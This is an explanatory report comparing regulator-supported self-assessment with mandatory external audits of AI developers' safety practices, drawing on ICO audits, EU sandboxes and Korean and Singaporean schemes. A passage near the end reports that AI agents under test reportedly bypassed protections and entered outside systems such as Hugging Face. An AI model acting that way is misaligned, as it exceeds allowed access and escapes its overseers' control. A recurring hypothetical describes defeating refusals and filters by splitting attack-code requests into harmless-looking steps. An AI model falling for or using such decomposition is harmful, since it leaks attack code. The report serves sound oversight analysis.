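# Regulator-supported self-assessment and mandatory external audit of AI developers' safety practices

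## What is being compared?

Regulator-supported self-assessment and mandatory external audit are two ways to check whether an AI developer manages the dangers of its models. These dangers include criminals using a model to break into computers, models acting in ways their makers did not intend, and thieves copying a model. Under regulator-supported self-assessment, the company's own staff examine its practices, and a public authority supplies criteria, tools, advice or a review of the result. Under a mandatory external audit, the law requires the company to let outsiders examine its practices against stated criteria and report a conclusion.

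Some American states have passed laws on AI developers' safety practices, while the federal government has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards. *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, reports that California has required large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents since January 2026, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

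This comparison mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best, and includes companies that significantly extend an existing model. Each law sets its own criteria for which developers it covers.

### One failed safeguard, three examinations

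In a hypothetical case, a company is three weeks from releasing a model. It has trained the model to refuse requests for working attack code, and it runs a filter that blocks such code if the model writes it anyway. The company's testers try 2,000 prompts, and the safeguards hold against almost all of them. But when a tester splits a request into harmless-looking steps, attack code gets through about one time in thirty.

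Under plain self-assessment, the finding stays inside the company. The testers write it up, and the managers responsible for the release decide whether one in thirty matters and whether to move the date. Few outsiders could have found the fault as easily, because the testers can switch the filter off to see which half of the safeguard failed and can ask the engineer who built it. But they work for people who want the model released. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for external audits, describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet launch dates. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, cites research in which companies often failed to act on bad results from their own tests. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president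 on communications policy, came to a similar view after asking the public about AI accountability in 2023. Its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) says that the effect of an internal test depends on how staff pass it on and how much management cares.

Suppose instead that the company invites a regulator to carry out a cooperative examination. The regulator comes with the organisation's consent and tries to help it find and fix faults, as Britain's Information Commissioner does in data protection audits. The officials ask how the team tests the safeguard. The testers show them the split requests, and the officials suggest a repair, such as a filter that reads the whole conversation instead of the last message, and agree a date for it. No fine follows, so the company risks little by being candid, but it also risks little by withholding information. A company that would rather not discuss the one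 in thirty can leave those tests out of the folder, and a company with much to hide can decline the visit.

A developer cannot decline a mandatory external audit. The auditor reads the test logs, interviews the testers, tries her own prompts on the model and compares the results with the criteria. Any failure she identifies then appears in a report that the developer's release managers did not write. Depending on the law, a regulator may read that report and order a repair or seek a penalty.

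The auditor can still miss the fault. If the auditor only has to check that the company follows its own policy, and the policy does not mention split requests, the company passes. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that checking a company's claims achieves little when the claims are trivial, so auditors should also measure the company against outside standards. Compulsion can also discourage companies from testing thoroughly or recording the results. Bogen notes that legal advisers may resist written records of internal tests, for fear that investigators will later demand them. BSA, a trade association of software companies, told NTIA that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if the law made them publish the results. BSA's members have an obvious interest in not publishing, which makes its claim less reliable, but the incentive is real enough. In the invented company,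 someone might tell the test team not to try split requests.

### Five questions

Regulator-supported self-assessment and mandatory external audit usually differ in who sets the criteria, who gathers the evidence, who judges it, who pays, and what happens after a bad result, though individual schemes vary.

| | Plain self-assessment | Regulator-supported self-assessment | Cooperative examination | Mandatory external audit |
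|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The developer | The regulator, or the developer with the regulator's advice | The regulator, often after talks with the developer | Lawmakers, a regulator or a standards body; sometimes the developer, through its own policy |
| Who gathers the evidence? | The developer's staff | The developer's staff, with the regulator's tools or advice | The regulator's staff, from what the developer shows them | The auditor, with whatever access the law secures |
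| Who judges it? | The developer's managers | The developer's managers; the regulator may review their judgement | The regulator | The auditor |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer for its staff, the regulator for its help | Usually the regulator | Usually the developer |
| What follows a bad result? | Whatever the managers decide | Advice | Advice and an agreed repair | A reported finding, then orders or penalties if the law provides them |

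In an auditee-pays arrangement, the audited company both chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. A developer can also pay for an audit without choosing the auditor, for instance through a levy.

The last row matters a great deal. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, November 2026) quotes Bogen's view that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A regulator on a friendly visit may have such tools in reserve. If the company leaves faults unfixed, the regulator can escalate from advice to warnings, compulsory examination and penalties. A friendly visit backed by possible escalation could therefore put more pressure on a company than a compulsory audit that has no consequences.

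The developer's own policy, in the first row, is usually its safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The invented company might promise to hold back any model that can write working attack code until the safeguards pass a specified test.

A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists car-making, healthcare and high-rise building among the industries that have adopted the method. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the argument must be about the outcome, so a developer cannot simply show that it ran the best available tests. The invented company would have to show why the model is safe enough despite a leak of one in thirty, perhaps because the company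 shuts down accounts within minutes of their sending such requests.

### Three distinctions that debates often merge

Whether an examination is internal or external depends on who carries it out. Researchers commonly distinguish between first-party examiners, who work for the company, second-party examiners, who have a contract with it, and third-party examiners, who are more independent. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree. She asks who controls which systems the examiner sees and which questions the examiner may ask, who decides what becomes public, and whether the examiner hopes for more work from the company.

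Her two cases from hiring software show how much audits can differ even when both are external and voluntary. HireVue, which sells an assessment based on video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA and released the report only to readers who accepted a legal agreement. The report did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced its wording. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, opened one of its systems to university researchers for what they called a cooperative audit. The researchers published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget. Pymetrics paid through a research grant before it saw the results, and it gave up any right to edit the findings except to keep proprietary information out. Other scholars still complained of a conflict of interest.

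A government examiner is not necessarily the most independent. Bogen gives only a middling rating to the 2024 agreements for the US AI Safety Institute to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, because the parties did not disclose the terms. The arrangement was external, voluntary and cooperative. Brundage and colleagues report that the institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

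An examination is mandatory if the developer may not refuse it, regardless of who does it. California's law of January 2026 requires developers' own staff to write and publish a safety framework. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, two further California laws, signed in September 2026, regulate who may audit and create a class of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors with a government credential, but do not require developers to hire one. A developer that hires an IVO may reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

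Developers have disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records that Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments on matters such as pre-deployment testing. As a middle option, the accounting firm PwC proposed requiring companies to disclose outside assurance or explain why they had none.

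The contrast between cooperative and adversarial concerns trust. In an adversarial audit the examiner does not take the developer's statements on trust and looks for what it may have missed or hidden. People tend to assume that a compulsory audit is adversarial, and often it is not. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, and the central measurement is a ratio:

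impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American employment tests generally use as a warning threshold. An auditor can calculate this from the company's figures without suspecting wrongdoing. The examination of Meta's advertising system was also compulsory and similarly limited in scope. In a 2022 settlement of a case over discriminatory housing advertisements, the Department of Justice required Meta to hire an outside reviewer to check the system against metrics the two sides had negotiated.

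The *Gender Shades* study had no legal force and was far more adversarial. Its researchers tested commercial face-analysis products without an invitation, which they could do because anyone could use the products. They compared error rates across groups defined by gender and skin tone. According to Bogen, the researchers credit the work with leading three major providers to reduce the gaps substantially.

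### What the examiner can reach

That last condition matters more for frontier models, where an examiner cannot buy much of what they need. An examiner with black-box access can send prompts to a model and read the outputs, but cannot inspect its internals. This access is enough to discover that split requests work.

Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals or records, such as the probabilities it uses to pick each next word. The examiner can then see how close the model came to complying when it refused. The boundary with black-box access is not quite settled. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written-out intermediate reasoning as gray-box material, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box access.

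White-box access covers the model's internal calculations and its weights, the numbers the developer sets by training that determine how the model behaves. The examiner can trace why a refusal broke down, or train the model further to see whether a dormant ability appears. But white-box access would not give the examiner the test team's log. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests.

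In its request for public comment, NTIA (2023) observed that independent audits may range from black-box adversarial audits, which the examiner conducts without the company's help, to white-box cooperative audits, which involve substantial access to models and processes. Access and cooperation are linked because the weights and logs are on the company's machines, so an uninvited examiner can test only the public product. Deep access usually requires either the developer's cooperation or legal compulsion.

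The two pairs need not go together. A cooperative audit can be shallow. Casper and colleagues found that the voluntary external audits publicly known by January 2024 had relied mainly on black-box access. A suspicious examiner can also have deep access if a law or contract secures it. Brundage and colleagues put an audit thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company at the top of the four AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale of how much confidence an audit can support, though they say that nobody can yet carry out such an audit. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access near that of an employee, can be brought in voluntarily or required by law. Some companies have offered to host them, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would place them in frontier laboratories.

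### A model, a system or a company

An examiner also needs to know what to examine. It may be the trained model alone. It may be the deployed system, which adds filters, standing instructions, tools the model can use and account monitoring. Or it may be the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, security and decision-making.

The choice of what to assess can reverse the verdict. In the invented case, the model fails if it writes attack code when a tester splits the request. The system could still pass if the filter caught the code every time, and it fails only because the filter misses some. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to test one part and draw a conclusion about the whole, and they want auditors to examine the organisation too. A company can do harm with a model that it uses only internally, and a test of its public products would miss that model.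 Brundage and colleagues therefore include board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff in their list of useful evidence. For the invented company, those records would show whether anyone told the managers about the one in thirty before they approved the release.

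## What happens in a cooperative examination?

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined, with their consent, companies that make AI products, and it has described its method in detail. Its auditors ask whether an organisation handles personal information lawfully, fairly and securely. A safety regulator could follow the same steps but ask different questions, such as whether a model can write attack code. In autumn 2026 the ICO became the Information Commission's Office, still abbreviated ICO, and a board replaced its single commissioner.

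### From invitation to follow-up

An organisation can ask the ICO for a free audit, or the ICO can propose one. In its guide to AI audits, the ICO explains that it ranks candidates by risk, based on complaints, reported breaches, press coverage, tips from whistleblowers and how many people a failure could hurt. It ranks volunteers in the same way, so a company that asks for an audit may not get one.

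The two sides then hold an introductory meeting to settle the scope. The auditors bring a draft letter of engagement and whatever their colleagues know about complaints against the organisation. The guide lists 13 areas the audit may cover, including statistical accuracy, discrimination, security and human review of the system's decisions. The organisation can also raise its own concerns. One body that the ICO audited in 2022–23 later said it would have liked more flexibility over the scope, which suggests that the auditors do not simply accept the scope an organisation proposes.

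The auditors next carry out a desk review. They ask for policies, technical specifications, product design documents, risk registers and data protection impact assessments, which analyse the risks a system poses to the people whose data it handles. They may also ask for operating figures or meet key staff. They use what they learn to decide what to pursue in the interviews.

The interviews take up most of the audit itself, which lasts three to five days and takes place partly by video and partly on site. The organisation draws up the timetable with the auditors. The auditors talk to the staff responsible for each area and watch them work, sometimes over a shared screen. They examine selected cases of the system handling personal data and, "where appropriate", test the controls, meaning the safeguards the organisation says it has. At the end of each day they tell their contact about any concerns,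 so that the organisation can look for more evidence while the audit is still under way. This helps prevent later disputes over missing documents, but it also alerts the organisation to what the auditors may pursue next.

A draft report usually follows within 10 to 15 working days. It rates each area, describes the faults and the risks they create, and ranks the recommendations by priority. The organisation must accept, partially accept or reject each recommendation and fill in an action plan that states how the work will be done, by whom and by when. It can comment on the findings, but the ICO decides what the final report contains.

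The ICO publishes only an executive summary of its overall opinion, the good practice it saw and the areas that need improvement. The detailed findings stay private, so customers and researchers cannot judge for themselves how serious a fault was. The ICO lists a follow-up review on its website as the last step of an audit.

The ICO is frank about how much a visit of this length can establish: its findings "cannot be deemed to be conclusive".

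Suppose the invented company with the leaky attack-code filter invited a safety regulator that worked this way. The officials would learn about the one in thirty if they requested the test log or interviewed the tester who had split the requests. But the company drafts the interview timetable and could put forward a manager who had seen only the summary. The officials could ask for the tester by name if they knew about her.

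### A toolkit for organisations on their own

The ICO also publishes a data protection audit framework that organisations can use to audit themselves. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog launches data protection audit framework to help organisations improve compliance*, the framework has nine toolkits, including one on AI. Each comes with a tracker that organisations can download to assess their compliance and record what they still have to do.

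This is a simple form of regulator-supported self-assessment. An organisation can do all this without an auditor's visit, so the toolkit can reach far more organisations than the audit team can. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO launches audit framework to aid organisations’ compliance*, the ICO had so far issued 37 audit reports in the year of the launch, 16 of them in criminal justice.

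The tracker depends on staff who can recognise faults. The ICO's audits of recruitment software give some idea of how often staff cannot recognise them.

### The audits of recruitment software

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO carried out consensual audits of companies that develop or provide AI tools for hiring. Some of the tools searched databases for suitable candidates. Others scored applications, or assessed people through games, written answers or video interviews. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the auditors covered the same ten areas at every company:

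- privacy management
- data minimisation (collecting no more than the tool needs) and purpose limitation (not reusing data for incompatible purposes)
- relationships with third parties
- information security
- transparency
- impact assessments and risk management
- trade-offs between privacy and other interests
- the use of personal data to train and test the AI
- accuracy, fairness and bias
- human review

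Many companies checked their tools for bias, often using the impact ratio described earlier, with 0.8 as the minimum. But several did not know their candidates' gender or ethnicity, so they inferred it, often from their names. The ICO objected that companies often did this without a lawful basis and without telling the candidates. It also found that the companies generally could not show that the guesses were accurate enough to reveal bias.

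An invented example shows how bad guesses can hide a real problem. Suppose a tool assesses equal numbers of men and women and selects 40 per cent of the men and 28 per cent of the women. The true ratio is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70, well below the threshold. Now suppose that the company infers gender from names and gets one person in five wrong, at random, in each group. The selection rates it measures are:

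labelled as women: (0.8 × 28) + (0.2 × 40) = 30.4 per cent

labelled as men: (0.8 × 40) + (0.2 × 28) = 37.6 per cent

The measured ratio is 30.4 ÷ 37.6 = 0.81, so the tool passes. The company has run a standard test, and its staff could report the result in a self-assessment in good faith.

Another company had built a large database of potential candidates from job networking sites and data vendors. It stated in its privacy notice that it kept each profile for one year, but the year restarted whenever it updated a profile, so in practice it kept most of the database indefinitely. Someone filling in a tracker could have recorded the official retention period without noticing this. The same company had split its data between training and testing, but it was unclear how it kept the two sets apart. If a developer tests a tool on the data that trained it, errors and bias may go unnoticed until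 the tool is in use.

Some companies wrongly described themselves as processors, which only handle data on a client's instructions. They were controllers, which decide how and why to use the data and have wider duties. Some had tried to pass all responsibility to the recruiters who bought their tools. A company that mistakes its legal role will answer the wrong questions, even if it completes the form honestly.

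Some faults were obvious, such as tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One company had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, on the basis that it was "at least better than random". The ICO was fairly lenient in that case because the tool gave only indicative grades in limited areas and recruiters could change them. The ICO warned that the same standard would usually be unlawful for a tool that made hiring decisions on its own.

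The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97 per cent of the recommendations and partially accepted the rest, which the report's executive summary rounds up to full acceptance. Asked to score the experience out of ten, the companies gave it 9.7 for improving their understanding of the privacy risks in their tools, 9.3 for improving their understanding of the law, 9.3 for helping to raise awareness among senior leaders, and 9.0 for helping to reduce the risks.

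### Did the companies fix the faults?

These figures are good evidence that the companies did not resent the auditors, but much weaker evidence that the tools improved. A company that accepts a recommendation is only promising to fix a problem, and it has good reason to promise this when the regulator asking for the fix can also penalise it.

The ICO followed up with "certain organisations" that still had significant risks or areas of non-compliance. It reviewed their evidence and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations, which could describe anything from early planning to a completed fix. The ICO does not say how many fixes companies completed, or whether the companies that had guessed ethnicity from names later measured bias more accurately.

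The ICO's figures for its audits as a whole are somewhat more informative. In the year to April 2023, before the recruitment programme, the ICO completed 71 audits and 25 follow-up reviews. At follow-up, it found that organisations had carried out, or were carrying out, 96 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted. The ICO does not separate finished work from work in progress. The follow-ups also covered only a minority of audits. Even the previous year's total, which was about 48 judging by the growth the ICO reports, is about twice the number of follow-ups. In its overview of police audits between October 2020 and March 2023, the ICO counts 16 audits and nine follow-ups.

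After the ICO audited the games industry, some companies switched off chat, friends lists and push notifications by default for British players under 18. Some had added a children's privacy check to game development that could stop a whole project. The ICO also reviewed how public bodies shared data under the Digital Economy Act 2017, and in most cases the bodies had carried out most of its recommendations by the time it followed up. These cases suggest that advice can change a product without a fine, though the ICO chose the examples itself.

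Other fixes took years. The Department for Education published a closure summary of its ICO audit in October 2023, but its *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary 2025 update* (2025) still reported further work on privacy notices and on a map of its data. Organisations also told the ICO why some recommendations were difficult. One had thousands of supplier contracts to update, another could not pay for the data protection audits the ICO wanted, and some systems could not do what the recommendation required. A regulator would misjudge cases like these if it treated every unfinished action as a sign of bad faith.

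The satisfaction scores have a more obvious weakness, since they come from organisations that the ICO had just examined and might examine again. An organisation may also be satisfied because its audit was undemanding. Still, some of the bodies audited in 2022–23 did complain. One comment called a few of the recommendations "quite trivial", and another asked the ICO to explain how to carry out tasks such as mapping data flows. That request for more help fits the purpose of the visit, but it also suggests that the advice can be too general to act on.

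The findings also rest on limited evidence. For the recruitment audits, the ICO lists its main methods as desk reviews of policies, interviews with staff, and reviews of documents such as system specifications and management information. It does not list independent tests of the tools. The auditors could therefore notice that a company had no accuracy test, or that its bias test relied on guesses, but they had no measurements of their own to check against the company's. *Gender Shades* reported error rates that the companies had not supplied, despite having less access to company records. If an AI developer's tests missed a dangerous ability, an ICO-style audit could miss it too, even if the developer's records were complete and orderly.

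The ICO describes its findings as a snapshot, and companies may have changed their tools since. The ICO also left out generative AI, such as chatbots and software that drafts job advertisements, and AI that processes biometric data. The products it examined were therefore quite different from the frontier models that concern safety regulators.

### Supervision of generative AI developers

After the recruitment audits, the ICO audited 28 suppliers of school software in 2024 and 2025, Leiu reports in *ICO spotlight on Edtech*. The ICO chose a looser arrangement, which it calls supervision, for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run.

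In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to cover 11 developers. It chose them for their share of the British market, their use of higher-risk training data and the likelihood that they were breaking the law. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had changed, or committed to change, their data protection practices. The programme appears to be the closest the ICO has come to auditing the makers of generative AI. According to the law firm TLT's summary, *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the ICO chose what to focus on based on information from the developers and its own view of where the law was uncertain.

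Even so, it found that developers had not shown why they needed personal data for each stage of training, or explained whether they could have collected it differently. Their privacy notices were vague and scattered over several documents. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* adds that many developers did not know well enough whether their training data contained personal information. This is a particular problem for a regulator that relies on developers for information.

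The outcomes so far are mostly documents and commitments. TLT reports that developers published or rewrote notices about model training and agreed to provide evidence that their training approaches work. A clearer notice helps people who want to object to the use of their data, but it does not change the data or the model. The ICO says it is monitoring progress. It also acknowledges that current training practices make legal compliance technically difficult, and it has raised the question with the government. Talking to developers may have helped the ICO see that difficulty, but it has not settled what developers must do in the meantime.

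The ICO paused its engagement with the eleventh developer, X.AI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system. The investigation was still under way in October 2026.

The ICO was by then also making enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute about recent tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human oversight. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The ICO wanted to know what risk assessments and safeguards the developers and their testing partners had in place at the time. Its supervision programme had concentrated on training data, transparency and people's rights over their data, so it was unlikely to reveal such weaknesses in advance.

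### The power behind the invitation

The ICO can also audit organisations without their consent, by issuing an assessment notice under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Its guide to AI audits mentions this power in the same pages that describe the audit as "positive and educative". Even in a consensual audit, the ICO reserves the right to take enforcement action if it discovers a serious breach, though it expects to do so rarely. Organisations invited to a voluntary audit therefore know that the ICO could compel one, which may partly explain the acceptance figures.

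The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, written for its own staff, explains that assessment notices are for organisations whose handling of data poses high risks, or which repeatedly fail to comply. The teams that deal with complaints and investigations usually request them. If the grounds are too weak for a notice, staff can propose a consensual audit instead. The ICO may revise some of this practice, since Slaughter and May report that it has promised updated guidance on enforcement after a consultation in October 2025.

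An organisation that agrees to a consensual audit can still receive a notice. In one case in the manual, the ICO issued a notice to an organisation that had already agreed to an audit, because it had evidence of many high risks affecting a large number of people.

A standard notice gives the organisation at least 28 days to prepare, and an urgent one at least seven. In exceptional cases the ICO can give less time, or none. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal, which may cancel the notice or narrow it, so the ICO has to be able to justify everything it asks for. It must also set out the scope, the documents and the staff it needs in the notice and its terms of reference, because the organisation can refuse access to anything the ICO adds later. During a consensual visit, by contrast, auditors can ask to follow up a surprising answer, and the organisation may agree.

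Compulsion also changes the interviews. The ICO warns its auditors that organisations under a compulsory audit notice can become more guarded and may bring note-takers or lawyers. The auditors' own notes may become evidence before a tribunal. The ICO's warning is based on practice, without a count of what people disclosed in each kind of audit, but the ICO runs both voluntary and compulsory audits and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference.

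A compulsory audit can still end in cooperation. If the auditors find few or minor breaches, the ICO follows up as it would after a consensual audit. If the breaches are serious but the organisation accepts every recommendation and shows it is willing to act, the ICO can offer voluntary compliance. The organisation then submits evidence at regular intervals, and the auditors either confirm that each action is complete or explain why the evidence falls short. If progress stalls, the ICO can still take enforcement action. The recruitment report does not describe similar checks on whether the companies that took part by consent completed their recommended actions.

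If the organisation disputes the findings and the ICO remains confident in them, the ICO can begin formal enforcement. It may then need weeks or months to prepare even a preliminary notice.

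## Where else do governments help AI developers check themselves?

The ICO's audits have counterparts in several other countries. The European Union is setting up supervised trials for AI products, South Korea's privacy regulator reviews services before they launch, and Singapore pairs companies with specialist testers. China requires providers to test themselves against a state standard, then decides whether they may launch. In Britain and the United States, government scientists test the most capable models by agreement with their developers.

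| | Who examines? | Against whose criteria? | Does anyone test the model? | What does the developer gain? | What happens if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | The developer, under a national authority's supervision | The AI Act | The developer | Guidance and protection from fines | Repairs, or an end to the trial |
| South Korea's prior adequacy review | The privacy regulator | Korean privacy law | The regulator mostly checks plans and records | Protection from sanctions | The protection lapses |
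| Singapore's assurance pilots | Private testing firms | Voluntary government guidelines | The firms test the finished application | Test results and experience | No official consequence |
| China's filing system | The developer or a firm it hires, then the authority | A state standard | Both | Permission to offer the service to the public | No launch |
| British and American testing agreements | Government scientists | The scientists' own | The scientists, sometimes with deep access | Expert testing | Nothing, unless another part of government acts |

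### Europe's regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to run at least one sandbox for AI or share one with other states. The original deadline was August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, extended it to 2 August 2027 (*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, a 2026 bulletin from the law firm Lewis Silkin).

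Companies join AI regulatory sandboxes voluntarily. Each company agrees with the authority on a plan for what it will build and test, which can include trials in real-world conditions. Officials explain what the EU AI Act requires and help the company identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They do not have to run their own tests, so all the evidence may come from the company. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a service mainly for businesses with new and complex legal questions.

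At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what the two sides learned. The company can show it to the bodies that later certify or police the product, which must take it "positively into account". The report may speed up approval but does not grant it. It can be made public only if the company and the authority both agree, and the European Commission needs the company's consent to see it.

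The main attraction is probably protection from fines. A company that keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them also supervised the system and gave guidance. It does not cover claims for damages. If the invented company tested its leaky attack-code filter in a sandbox and installed the officials' suggested repair, but some code still got through, it would not be fined. A hospital that lost its computers to that code could still sue.

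The authority keeps its ordinary powers. The company must adequately address any significant risk the trial reveals, and if it cannot, the authority can suspend or end the trial.

Few companies have had the chance to take part. Marcelin cites a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern from August 2025, when only Spain had a working sandbox. Five other states were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring and medical tools under the Act. The Spanish authority used what it learned to publish compliance guidelines that December, so companies outside the sandbox benefited too.

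Marcelin reports no measurement of whether the 12 systems became safer. Older evidence from financial technology suggests that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and attracted venture investment. Both benefit the companies, but investors' confidence is poor evidence that a product is safe. Marcelin also warns that providers may pick the country with the least demanding sandbox, since national authorities will differ in staff and money.

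The amended Act allows the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox for systems that the office supervises directly, which include products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A frontier developer's chatbot could therefore qualify, but start-ups and other smaller companies would have priority. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the same amendments allow the office to inspect companies' premises and fine them, so a developer would be asking for help from an authority that can also punish it.

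### South Korea's review before launch

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) offers similar protection to companies that ask it to review a service at the design stage. PIPC's *신뢰 기반 인공지능 데이터 규범, 첫 발 떼다* (2023), the press release announcing the scheme, sets out three routes for a company that is unsure of the law. If the company only needs to know what a rule means, the commission's AI privacy team explains it. If the law forbids the plan or does not address it, the team suggests a regulatory sandbox, which can temporarily exempt a company from a rule. The third route, the prior adequacy review, is for services that can be lawful if the company adopts certain safeguards.

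The company applies with a business plan that explains what data it will collect, how it will process it, what could go wrong and how it would prevent this. The company and the commission then draw up a compliance plan, in principle within 60 days. If the company carries out the safeguards and circumstances do not change, the commission will not penalise it afterwards. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC operating regulations for Prior Appropriateness Review System* dates the pilot to October 2023 and the operating rules to March 2024.

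Meta used the review for a tool that finds scam advertisements that use stolen photographs of celebrities. The tool compares faces in suspicious advertisements with the stored facial measurements of celebrities who have consented, so it also has to measure the faces of people who have not consented. According to Asia Business Daily's *Stop Celebrity Impersonation Ads*, Meta agreed to use each of those measurements for a single comparison, delete it immediately, and give the commission evidence such as server logs. Those logs would be a better check than a written policy because they record what the system did, though Meta's own staff would still supply them.

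The conditions can be specific. South Korea's public water company wanted an AI system to read posts in online neighbourhood groups for signs of problems such as muddy tap water. Asia Business Daily's *AI-Powered Water Supply Accident Detection* (2026) reports that the company first had to tell group members which boards it would read and give them a choice. It also had to remove names and phone numbers automatically and monitor whether the system deleted irrelevant posts.

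Naver, the company behind South Korea's leading search engine, asked for a review of AI Tab, a chatbot that personalises its answers with users' search, blog and shopping histories. MLex's *Naver's 'AI Tab' clears South Korean adequacy review ahead of launch* (2026) reported the approval on 1 June. The commission required Naver to give users a clear way to opt out of personalisation and to publish information on the data used. Digital Today reports that Naver must also stop the chatbot from inferring sensitive information about users or including account and credit card numbers in its answers. An outsider could partly test this last condition by questioning the chatbot. The commission said it would check all the conditions after launch.

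After two years the scheme had covered 15 services. MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025) adds that seven had launched and passed follow-up checks on matters such as consent, notices and encryption. This is better evidence than the ICO offered for its recruitment audits, because the Korean commission confirmed that the safeguards were in place. It does not show that the reviews reduced data leaks. The commission was also checking plans it had helped write, and a regulator may find it awkward to declare its own advice inadequate.

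The companies said the review had reduced their legal uncertainty, though many wanted PIPC to publish more anonymised cases. Since each review covers one service, others can learn from it only if PIPC shares its reasoning. It has started to do so, and says it uses cases from the reviews in its guidelines for public bodies, some of which lack experts in AI and privacy.

### Singapore's outside testers

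Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed AI Verify, a testing framework with free software that companies can run themselves. Unlike the ICO's toolkit, the software can test an AI system directly.

In February 2025 IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, added outside testers in a pilot. Seventeen organisations that used generative AI each worked with one or two of 16 specialist testing firms. Some organisations had already chosen their testers, and the foundation found testers for others, according to its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Almost all of the applications were already in use, mostly with people checking their output, so the tests usually came too late to prevent a faulty launch.

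According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, the pilot tested applications but not the foundation models they ran on. Such testing suits a bank that has bought a chatbot, since the bank can change the chatbot's instructions and filters but not the model. It is less useful for judging the company that trained the model.

IMDA also drafted a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines for such tests. AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* lists the four risks it covered at the time of the pilot's report:

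- hallucination, when a model presents false statements as fact
- undesirable content
- disclosure of data
- vulnerability to adversarial attack, meaning inputs designed to defeat the safeguards

The split requests in the invented case would come under the last of these. But the list does not cover whether the underlying model can write working attack code, which is the kind of question a frontier developer's safety framework is meant to address.

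The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. It is closer to a matchmaking service than to the EU's sandboxes. According to the OECD, it aims to make generative AI easier to adopt, inform testing standards and help a market for testing grow. Participants use the Starter Kit as "baseline guidance". In 2026 the AI Verify Foundation was preparing a further scheme to recognise competent testers, according to its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This would help buyers who cannot judge a tester's skill themselves.

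IMDA and the foundation designed the pilot to learn what to test and how. They did not set out to measure whether the applications became safer, and the participation figures do not measure this either.

In a separate Singaporean project, three government agencies worked with Google, a frontier developer, for about four months from August 2025. They tested computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer much as a person would. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes tests of three uses with different levels of risk, including automated quality checks for the government. Because the project studied how agents behave, it could help officials write better rules without examining Google's own safety practices.

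### China's filing system

China also relies on self-assessment, but a company that fails the assessment cannot lawfully launch its service. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in the country. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

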